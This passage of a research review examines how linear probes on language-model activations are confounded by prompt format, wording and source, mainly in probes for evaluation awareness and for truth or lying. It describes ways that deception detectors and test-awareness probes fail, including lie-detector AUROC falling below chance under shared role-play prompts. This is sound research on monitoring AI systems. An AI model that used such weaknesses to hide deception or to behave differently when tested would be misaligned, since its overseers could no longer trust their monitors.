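**Probes can often decode the changed word.** Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, wrote ten versions of each arithmetic question, differing only in one digit, and subtracted the ten versions' average activation from each. A linear probe at the last prompt token then identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and at least 92% of the time in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B (chance was 10% for all four). In Ouro-1.4B, a probe also identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly. A probe that succeeds on minimal pairs may therefore be detecting whichever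 word the experimenter changed.

Even carefully matched prompts may not separate the state from the words that indicate it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe for whether a prompt is a test. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, which the paper argues makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. But they still differ in wording that indicates a test, such as a mention of a benchmark, and the probe could be detecting those words.

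One remedy is to make the state depend on a combination of edits to the prompt. In one prompt from the version of Jayabahu's game where the model has to infer the value, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and a bit is 1 if P holds fewer. Changing "fewer" to "more" flips the bit, and so does swapping the two numbers. With all four combinations in the data, neither the wording of the rule nor the order of the numbers predicts the bit by itself.

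In this version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. In the last third of the model, a probe trained on two of the four templates scored 0.93–0.98 on the other two. Copying one word can't explain that, although the model may have computed the comparison without using the result.

**Matched prompts should have the same final token and the same length.** As with the full stops in the cities data, a probe should perform at chance before the first layer when the final token is shared, which is a useful check for errors. Villuri and colleagues got 0.500 there for their two larger Qwen models. Lengths should match in tokens as well as characters, because the final token can still be at different positions in prompts with the same number of characters.

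**Answer options should be counterbalanced, and results reported separately for each order.** Jayabahu draws a new pair of answer letters for every trial, which keeps the correlation between the letter and the prescribed answer below 0.05 in absolute value. But averaging over the orders can hide a dependence on the letter. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes models that always pick the same letter in a choice between two values. When the options are swapped in half the trials, such a model chooses each value half the time and so appears indifferent. Similarly, a probe that reads only the letter could score 100% with one order and 0% with the other, for an average of 50%.

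**Each set of matched prompts should go entirely into either the training data or the test data.** Matched prompts are near-copies, so splitting a set causes the leakage that Yen found in NQ-Swap. Matched prompts also allow a stricter score. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) repeats the same research finding word for word in two prompts and changes only the causal question. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade mathematics support comparing two groups of schools on sixth-grade results, but not on ninth-grade results.

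Kong and Li count a pair only if the probe labels both prompts correctly. A probe that reads only the finding gives both prompts the same label, so it gets no pairs right. Probes on three models got 18 to 21 of 49 pairs right, while classifiers that saw only the text got at most four. Scored prompt by prompt, the probes had a balanced accuracy of about 0.66, which doesn't measure how often their labels changed correctly with the question.

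### Test questions and ordinary requests

A crossed design has changed how researchers interpret probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Earlier studies trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages and took high accuracy as evidence of this ability. But benchmark questions usually have a more rigid layout than users' messages, so the probes could have been detecting layout instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the layout and the type of prompt separately.

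| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as test questions |
| Free-form | First turns of MuTual dialogues | First messages of ShareGPT conversations |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, leaving out those that didn't suit either form.

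The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The rewritten messages were still slightly longer, and the MuTual turns were shorter.

Devbunova then trained two sets of logistic probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first set was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages. The second was trained on all four cells, with 80% of the prompts used for training and 20% for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified as evaluation.

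| Layer | Usual contrast: benchmark questions | Usual contrast: rewritten messages | All four cells: benchmark questions | All four cells: MuTual turns | All four cells: rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.8 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 99.2 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 7.2 |
| 31 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 6.0 |

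At layer 24, the probe trained on the usual contrast classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation and none of the MuTual turns, so it followed the format in both cases. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without a test layout had almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3 had originally added answers to some of the rewritten questions. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

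The results barely change from layer 8 onwards. Devbunova probed no earlier layers, so the table can't show whether the usual contrast is even more misleading near the input.

The first result shows that these probes cannot separate evaluation from benchmark format. It is less clear that 94.5% is an error rate, because the "deployment" label records where a message came from. Once DeepSeek-V3 has turned the message into a four-option question, a person might reasonably think it was a test too. Devbunova acknowledges that the result is also compatible with the model having some representation of being tested.

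How much models rely on prompt format may also depend on their size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons were about layout or artificial-looking content, compared with about 60% in models near 12 billion. However, stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a model's answer.

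### What the improved probe may be reading

Devbunova interprets the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that the second probe had learned the evaluation context. The probe may instead have learned to recognize the source dataset, because every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, directly or after rewriting, and no evaluation prompt does. The design crosses format with the label, but the source still predicts the label perfectly. Since the split is random, prompts from every source appear in both the training and test sets.

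A probe could therefore succeed by combining features of the sources, even if the model has no representation of being tested. MuTual turns are short lines of conversation between people, while ShareGPT messages are requests to a chatbot. The rewritten questions may also share traces of DeepSeek-V3's style that MMLU, ARC and GSM8K lack.

The MuTual result makes the source explanation more likely. Devbunova left out the task that makes MuTual an evaluation, so the first turn of a dialogue usually contains no question for the model and no sign of a test. Yet the second probe classified 100% of these turns as evaluation at layer 24. It's hard to see how it could do this except by detecting the kind of text.

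Devbunova also applied the layer-24 probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used in safety testing. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This is the closest thing to a test on new sources, and the probe trained on all four cells did no better than the other. The evidence isn't decisive, because these prompts look like direct requests from users and the model may not represent them as tests.

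Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, encountered the same overlap when probing for types of reasoning. They took deductive problems from one dataset, inductive ones from a second and abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a probe for the dataset necessarily did the same because the two labels were identical.

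They then removed from the activations everything that the dataset, the number of options and the response length could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation. But removing what the dataset predicts also removes the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the original probe had detected the type of reasoning. These data therefore don't justify attributing the separation to either format or reasoning.

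A better test for evaluation awareness would hold out whole sources, for example by training the probe without GSM8K, then testing it on GSM8K and on users' messages from another collection. Rewriting benchmark questions as casual requests would also put the same source in both formats, ideally with the same model rewriting the prompts in every condition. Even so, if "evaluation" means "taken from a benchmark", source and label can't be fully crossed. This is easier for world states, because one program can generate every state in every format.

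### Labels that coincide perfectly

Two labels can also coincide because of the model's instructions. In Jayabahu's game, the true value t and the prescribed answer a are the same on every ally trial. If a probe is trained only on those trials, its loss is the same function of w and b for both labels, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same probe. Adding ally trials, changing the penalty or testing on new ally trials can't distinguish the two labels.

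Details that shouldn't matter can change how such a probe behaves with rivals. Jayabahu fitted one ally-only probe to Llama-3.1-8B under each of two system prompts. When tested under one of these prompts, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

Adding rival trials breaks the tie, because there a = 1 − t. A probe that follows the prescribed answer now gets all the rival examples wrong. Adding the speaker's role doesn't rescue it:

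| Speaker | Prescribed answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The cases with a true value of 1 are at opposite corners of a square, so no linear probe can separate them from the others using only the prescribed answer and the role. A probe that succeeds on both allies and rivals must use something else in the activations. The mixed probe ranked the flag's value perfectly on rival trials. In the four trained models where Jayabahu compared its direction with the ally-only probe's, the cosine similarity was positive (0.53–0.59), so the mixed probe was not just the ally-only probe with its sign reversed.

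Mixed contexts rule out the prescribed answer as the whole explanation for the probe's results, but the probe could still be detecting a retained copy of the flag's value. Mixed contexts also require labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which someone monitoring a model for its first deception wouldn't have.

An experimenter can check for this overlap before training any probe. Some studies tell a model to be honest in half the prompts and deceptive in the other half, then label each prompt by its instruction. On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, that label agrees with whether the model actually lied in a share of cases equal to

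γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate of false answers under that instruction. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and the labels are identical. Jayabahu measured 1.000 for Gemma-2-9B under a plain instruction to lie and 0.519 when the prompt only hinted at it. At γ = 0.95, an experimenter needs about 500 trials to get 25 in which the labels disagree.

### Labels that usually agree

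A model's judgement of its own answers is usually right, so a probe for correctness may be detecting that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question from four models, kept one right and one wrong answer where possible, and asked the model whether each was correct. Judgement and correctness conflict when the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one.

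Lu trained difference-of-means probes using only correctness labels, on either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested each on cases from the other subject where the model's judgement was wrong. In all eight comparisons, the probes tracked the model's judgement, ranking wrong answers it endorsed above right answers it rejected. In Lu's simple linear model of the activations, a probe that mixes correctness and judgement ranks these answers according to whichever shifts the activations more. Similarly, the probe in the two-coordinate example tracks format because format causes the larger shift (3 versus 1). The comparisons use only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, so they don't show how often these probes would fail in ordinary use.

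Matching prompts on one feature can also reverse another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false answers they gave while playing roles such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone predicts these labels, so the researchers also placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for one earlier probe and from 0.901 to 0.328 for another.

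When true and false answers share a system prompt, the prompt no longer predicts the label, but the true answers go against the assigned role and are less likely than the false ones. A probe that had learned to treat compliant or likely answers as true would rank the false answers above the true ones. To counter this, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by their correctness.

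With these questions and one extra topic, the new probe scored 0.976 under the shared prompt, compared with 0.885 for the most similar earlier probe. On a separate test in which only the wrong answers followed a formatting instruction, the new probe scored 1.000 and the earlier probe scored 0.105.

In Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on separate tests for likelihood, the role's beliefs and compliance, but scored only 0.171 under the shared role-play prompt. Another, still unidentified confound probably explains that failure.

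## How the wording of the prompt changes what a probe finds

A crossed design keeps prompt format from predicting the label, but the experimenter still has to choose the words that put the model in each state. A probe for evaluation awareness, for example, needs some prompts that present a task as a test and others that present it as ordinary use, and there are many ways to word both. Noël measured how much the wording changes what a probe finds.

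Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, each a short paragraph that comes before a task. In one evaluation framing, Noël told the model that human supervisors were watching the session, and in one deployment framing that it was partway through a job for a user. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs, all with the same task text. For each pair, at every layer, Noël subtracted the average activation under the deployment framing from the average under the evaluation framing and used the difference as the probe direction.

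The test prompts were separate. They were the same 400 multiple-choice questions and user requests that Noël used for the word-count classifier. The score for a model was

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

This measure runs from 0 to 0.5 and does not depend on the sign of the direction, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7.

### The same models in different orders

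The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models, labelled by parameter count in billions. All three rows use the evaluation framing about supervisors, and only the deployment framing changes. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
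| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, but using only the third would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

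Correlations over four models can easily be large by chance, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves 20 times and fitted the trend with model size separately in each half. The slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.78 between halves, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so they depend much more on the framings than on which test prompts are included. Two other series of models also gave both negative and positive correlations, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four OLMo-2 models. However, 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5.

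Published studies disagree about whether scores rise with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that they did across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Manek found that the best AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 across three Gemma 2 models and followed no steady trend across six Qwen2.5 models.

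Noël attributes the disagreement to the choice of prompt, since both published correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairs produce. This shows only that prompt choice could cause such a disagreement. Both studies describe building their directions from 203 synthetic items and following the same earlier method, so they may well have used the same prompts. They also tested different models, and Noël notes that this alone makes their trends hard to compare.

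### Different framings, different directions

Noël also compared the directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

A component common to all pairs accounted for 27.3% of the variance in direction, the evaluation framing for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%. The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. If these percentages are right, directions that share neither have a cosine of only about 0.27.

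The 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks because the same paragraph comes before every task, so subtracting the averages leaves mostly the effect of that paragraph. Even a single task gives a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. In Manek's prompts, which vary more in wording, a single item gives 0.138.

The cosine across framings could also be low because a private chat and an agent's unfinished job are different situations, which an accurate model would represent differently. The shared 27.3% could even be a representation of being tested, but a researcher who uses only one pair of framings can't separate it from the rest of the direction, which is the larger part.

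A low cosine also doesn't guarantee that two probes will classify prompts differently, because they may differ mainly in coordinates that hardly vary from prompt to prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares truth probes using a cosine that accounts for how the activations vary. This measure predicts almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. In Noël's experiment, the changes in the models' scores are therefore stronger evidence of a practical problem than the angles.

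### Why more test prompts do not help

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to find out where the variation in scores came from. It divides the variance among the model, the framings, the test prompts and combinations of these. Only 0.8% of the variance came from consistent differences between the four Qwen2.5 models.

Much more of the variation came from the combination of model and framing. In the table above, the 7B model has the highest score in the first row and the lowest in the second. More test prompts would make both scores more precise, but the models would still rank differently in each row. Averaging over framings does help, because an advantage under one framing can offset a disadvantage under another. Averaged over all 36 pairs, the four models' scores span only 0.023, compared with 0.102 for the published scores of the same models.

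For k pairs of framings and n blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mt/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance due to consistent differences between models. The terms σ²_mf and σ²_mt measure how much those differences depend on the framings and the test prompts, respectively, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that new framings and new test prompts always gave the same differences between models.

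Adding test prompts barely helps, because it shrinks only the terms divided by n, and σ²_mf was 13.4 times σ²_mt. With one pair of framings, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings, with the original test prompts, would raise it to 0.541.

The usual standard is 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine pairs of framings if models really differ as much as published scores suggest, or ten using the variance measured in OLMo-2. With the much smaller differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough without more test prompts.

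The 0.8% comes from only four models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. We would also expect a small share if the models were about equally aware of being tested, so it does not show that the probe fails to detect awareness.

Details that published methods leave unstated mattered even more than the framings. Noël tried 12 versions of one published method, varying details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar effect with chat templates. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the default template gave a substantially higher peak than the other two they tried.

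### A floor from flipped signs

Because the score ignores sign and takes the best layer, even a meaningless direction will score above zero. Noël estimated how far above by modifying the direction that Manek used. That direction comes from about 200 questions, each with two possible answer letters, one labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment. If a_i and b_i are the activations for question i with each answer, the modified direction is

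d(s) = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

where n is now the number of questions and each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. Setting every s_i to +1 gives the original direction. Flipping about half the signs cancels most of what the differences have in common, while the model, prompts and scoring stay the same. The average score over 200 such draws is the *sign-flip floor*.

This control works only if the differences vary a lot from question to question. If every difference were the same vector, flipping signs would only shrink or reverse it, and the score would not change unless the signs cancelled exactly. Manek's questions are varied enough for the control to be informative, but with Noël's own framings the differences come close to being identical.

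Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published results, so Noël computed a floor for each. For four Qwen2.5 models, the floors were 70% to 116% of the published scores. The 0.5B model's published score was 0.211, and its floors were 0.148 and 0.206. The 7B model scored 0.190, below both of its floors (0.203 and 0.220). No model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations under both layouts.

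Meaningless directions score this well partly because the two kinds of test prompt are far apart in the activations. If δ is the difference between their averages and tr(Σ) is the total variance within each kind, summed over all coordinates, a random direction has an AUROC of roughly

Φ(d′/√2), where d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ)

once reversed rankings count as correct ones. This predicts 0.57 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.60. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the figure further. The 7B model's higher floor, 0.220, is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.72.

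The prompts also differ in their wording. The word-count classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe direction could score well by picking up prompt format. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. The classifier's higher AUROC doesn't show that words are more informative than activations, because it learned from the test set's own labels, whereas the probe directions came from other prompts.

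### What survives of the published results

Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result held up under the one correction Noël could apply. Subtracting the score expected from choosing the best of many layers reduced the correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the sign-flip control, which would have required the original prompts and new activations from all 15 models. The result has therefore been tested less strictly than Manek's scores.

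Manek's main finding was that the layer with the highest AUROC comes earlier in larger models. Noël found that the position of this layer is uncertain. Resampling the test prompts moved it across 26% of a model's layers in the median case and up to 83%. The best layer may still shift with model size, but these measurements are too imprecise to show it.

Noël's results concern what the score measures, and Noël does not claim that models lack a representation of being tested. A model could have one even if its score did not exceed the floor.

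### Truth probes and irrelevant premises

Truth probes also respond to wording that has no bearing on the label. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how a probe's output for a statement changes when another sentence comes before it. One statement answers the question of when New York has its shortest days, and a relevant premise says that December is in New York's winter. They also tried an unrelated premise and a scrambled one, in which random characters replace the letters of each word. Neither should change how likely the statement is to be true.

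Their error score divides the size of the unwanted change by the size of the change that the relevant premise causes:

error = |p(statement after irrelevant premise) − p(statement alone)| / |p(statement after relevant premise) − p(statement alone)|

An error of 0 means the irrelevant premise has no effect, and an error of 1 means it changes the probe's output as much as the relevant one does. The table shows results for logistic probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer. The first dataset contains school science questions, and the second contains descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given.

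| Data | Premises in training | Accuracy after relevant premise | Error, scrambled | Error, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | No | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science | Yes | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures | No | 85% | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Pictures | Yes | 95% | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Nonsense moved the output of the probes trained without premises about as far as real information did. Training with premises roughly halved the errors but did not remove them. High accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the relevant premises usually moved the output in the right direction. The error score ignores direction, so the irrelevant premises may have raised the output for some statements and lowered it for others.

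Schouten and colleagues point out that the weakness could come from either the probes or the model. They found it with several kinds of probe, which makes a flaw in any one method a less likely explanation. But most language models have seen little text in which a line of random characters comes before a fact, so the activations may shift for reasons unrelated to truth.

### Truth probes and reworded statements

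A probe that fails on reworded statements may have learned the original wording, or the model may no longer separate true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, investigated the second possibility by training and testing each probe on text altered in the same way. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. The study covers ten models and four datasets.

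Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements in their original form. The AUROC fell as altered versions of the statements became less probable according to the model. It fell about as fast for small neural-network probes, and faster when the model was asked directly whether a statement was true. For the neural-network probes, the standardised slope of the decline ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B.

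Translation sharply reduced the AUROC, even though it did not make the statements measurably less probable. Negation did not reduce the AUROC of the neural-network probes. Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, as the reversed scores reported by Poulis and colleagues showed. The negation result suggests that these failures come from the probe and that the activations still separate true statements from false ones.

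Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to the surface form of the text. But some of the loss could have a simpler cause, since a typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the sentence, and a model that reads French poorly may not understand the translated statement. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are artificial and that they did not test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

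*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested paraphrases with a fixed probe. The probe's honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on three kinds of paraphrase, in all five models. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop. This is strong evidence that the direction depended on wording, but only a probe trained on the paraphrases could show whether the models still separated the two classes.

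Some truth probes generalize much better across prompt formats. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on factual statements also worked on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt generally improved their accuracy, and it made little difference whether the answers in those examples were true.

### When a representation should change

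A defender of probes can reply that a good representation of the world has to change with the prompt. If a prompt describes someone unlocking a file, the output of a probe for whether the file is locked should change. Even a truth direction might reasonably change if a model takes on a role or accepts a premise for the sake of argument. Sensitivity to the prompt is a fault only when the change does not follow from the prompt's content.

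The best evidence for this reply comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To make the probe less dependent on what the model was likely to say, they included training prompts that told the model to give the opposite of every correct answer. They then compared the probe's scores for both answers to each question, first in an otherwise empty prompt and then after successive turns of a conversation. In these conversations, most of which were prewritten, the model played a role, for example by claiming to be conscious.

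The probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, they reversed, so that the non-factual answers scored as factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, conversation about consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
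| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, conversation about chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

If the probe had failed only because the prompts were long or unusual, it should have failed on the general questions too. Stories clearly presented as science fiction changed the scores much less. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the scores moved back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying beliefs.

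The change is real, but the probe may not have been measuring truth to begin with. It could have been tracking the answer that suits the current role, which is usually the true answer when the prompt assigns no role. The opposite-answer prompts rule out only the simplest version of this explanation. The probe's agreement with the model's own answers doesn't show which one it tracks, because a probe for the answer that suits the role would agree with them too.

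*How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between truth directions with and without a supporting text. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but were never identical. Relevant texts generally changed the direction or length of these vectors more than irrelevant or random texts did, as would be expected if the model were responding to content. Measuring that response still requires subtracting the effect of irrelevant text.

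Experimenters can also test a fixed probe on every prompt to check whether the change comes from refitting. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt for the game with allies and rivals. New probes fitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, fitted once under another system prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Most of the apparent change, including what looked like a reversal of the model's representation of the flag under some prompts, therefore came from the fitting. Comparing fixed with refitted probes would also help to interpret Poulis and colleagues' report that truth directions change when the prompt asks the model to assess correctness.

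If a fixed probe fails under a new wording but a refitted one succeeds, the state is still decodable, but along a different direction. If both fail, either the model no longer encodes the state linearly at that layer and token, or it failed to interpret the new text correctly. Asking the model a few simple questions about the reworded prompt would help distinguish these two cases.

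## Reading probe accuracy layer by layer

Experimenters usually fit a separate probe at each layer and plot its accuracy against depth. A rise in the curve may mean that the model computes the state around that layer, or that a confound has become readable there. Knowing what the probed vector could contain at each depth helps distinguish these explanations.

### What the last token can contain

At layer 0, before any processing, a probe can't beat chance on a final token that all prompts share, as with the full stops in the cities data. It gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC on a test set is exactly 0.5. Identical inputs leave no room for sampling noise, so even a score of 0.53 at layer 0 points to a problem in the set-up. There are a few common causes:

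- **The final tokens differ.** A tokeniser may merge a full stop with a closing quotation mark in some prompts and not in others.
- **The embeddings include position.** GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, so a probe can detect that prompts about locked files are one token longer.
- **The software numbers layers differently.** Some tools call the embeddings layer 0, while others use that number for the output of the first layer, where attention has already acted.
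- **The experimenter pooled scores across folds.** In cross-validation, a fold with more positive test examples leaves fewer for training. The probe's constant score is then lower for that fold, which pushes the pooled AUROC below 0.5.

A score of 0.5 at layer 0 doesn't rule out a difference in length. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models add position information through attention, so a probe on these models may detect length only from layer 1 onwards. The check also works only when the probe reads a token that all the prompts share. If it reads the last word of a sentence, or an average over several tokens, the layer 0 activations already encode which words are there.

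Attention in the first layer can copy information about individual earlier words, such as "not" or the letter of an answer option, to the last token. This is often enough to identify the prompt format, so a probe can decode a format confound from the earliest layers.

Checking whether a city and a country match takes at least one more step if the model combines the two names at the country's token. The first layer can bring the city to that token and combine it with the country, and the second can carry the result to the full stop. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues could therefore well be almost perfect by layer 4. A calculation in which each step needs the previous result generally takes more layers.

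### Moving information and making it linear

Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before and receives nothing else about the prompt. If H_ℓ stands for the vectors at all positions in layer ℓ, y for the label and I for mutual information, then

I(y; H_(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(y; H_ℓ) ≤ I(y; prompt)

The vectors at all positions in a later layer, taken together, can't contain more information about the label than those in an earlier layer, but the vector at a single position can, because attention moves information into it from other positions. If probe accuracy at the last token rises from one layer to the next, the model has moved information there or has put information already there into a form that a linear probe can read.

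The second possibility, making information linear, can include all the computation needed to recall a fact or do a sum. The text "37 + 15 = 52" completely determines whether the equation is true, so in terms of mutual information the answer is already present in the embeddings, but a decoder would have to add to read it from them. For "Paris is in France", the decoder would need some geographic knowledge, which the model has stored in its weights.

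It can also be a trivial operation. In the one-layer network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the subject and attribute vectors nearly cancel only when the statement is true. In a made-up version with two coordinates, the first is always 1 and the second measures the mismatch. The network then divides each vector by its length.

| Statement | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
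| True | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False | (1, 3) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| False | (1, −3) | (0.32, −0.95) |

Before rescaling, the true statement lies between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from them. After rescaling, a probe can do so using only the first coordinate. In the trained network, probes on the input embeddings or just before the normalisation step did no better than guessing the majority class, but probes just after that step succeeded. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation has this role in Pythia-6.9B, a full-sized language model, where truth became decodable gradually over many layers.

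To find out which kind of change caused a rise in probe accuracy, an experimenter can also fit a small neural network as a probe and test earlier tokens. If the neural network succeeds several layers before the linear probe at the same token, the information was already there in a form the linear probe could not read.

Comparing linear and neural network probes also helps explain why accuracy falls with depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used both kinds of probe on 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the linear probe's accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in early layers and decreased with depth. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. They interpret this as word identity becoming less linear. But their neural network did only slightly better than the linear probe at most depths, so later layers may instead have discarded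 some of the information, or stored it in a form that a network with 64 hidden units can't decode.

Differences in activation scale can also affect the curve. Li and Subramani found activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. When activations are large, a probe can separate the classes with small weights, so the same weight penalty restricts it less. Rescaling the coordinates at each layer reduces this problem.

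### Nine tasks at every layer

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 26 to 42 layers: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Besides the sentences about single cities, they used eight harder tasks, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. The false equations have answers that are wrong by 1 to 10, so that the error is not obvious from its size.

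The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column is for probes trained and tested on the same task. The last column gives the share of all variation in the activations that lies along the probe's direction.

| Group | Content of the statement | Where probes succeed | Share of variance, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One city's country | Near-perfect from layer 4 | 17.0% |
| Facts | One city's country, negated | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
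| Facts | Two cities' countries, joined by "and" | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| Counting | Number of cities in a country, from a list of two | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
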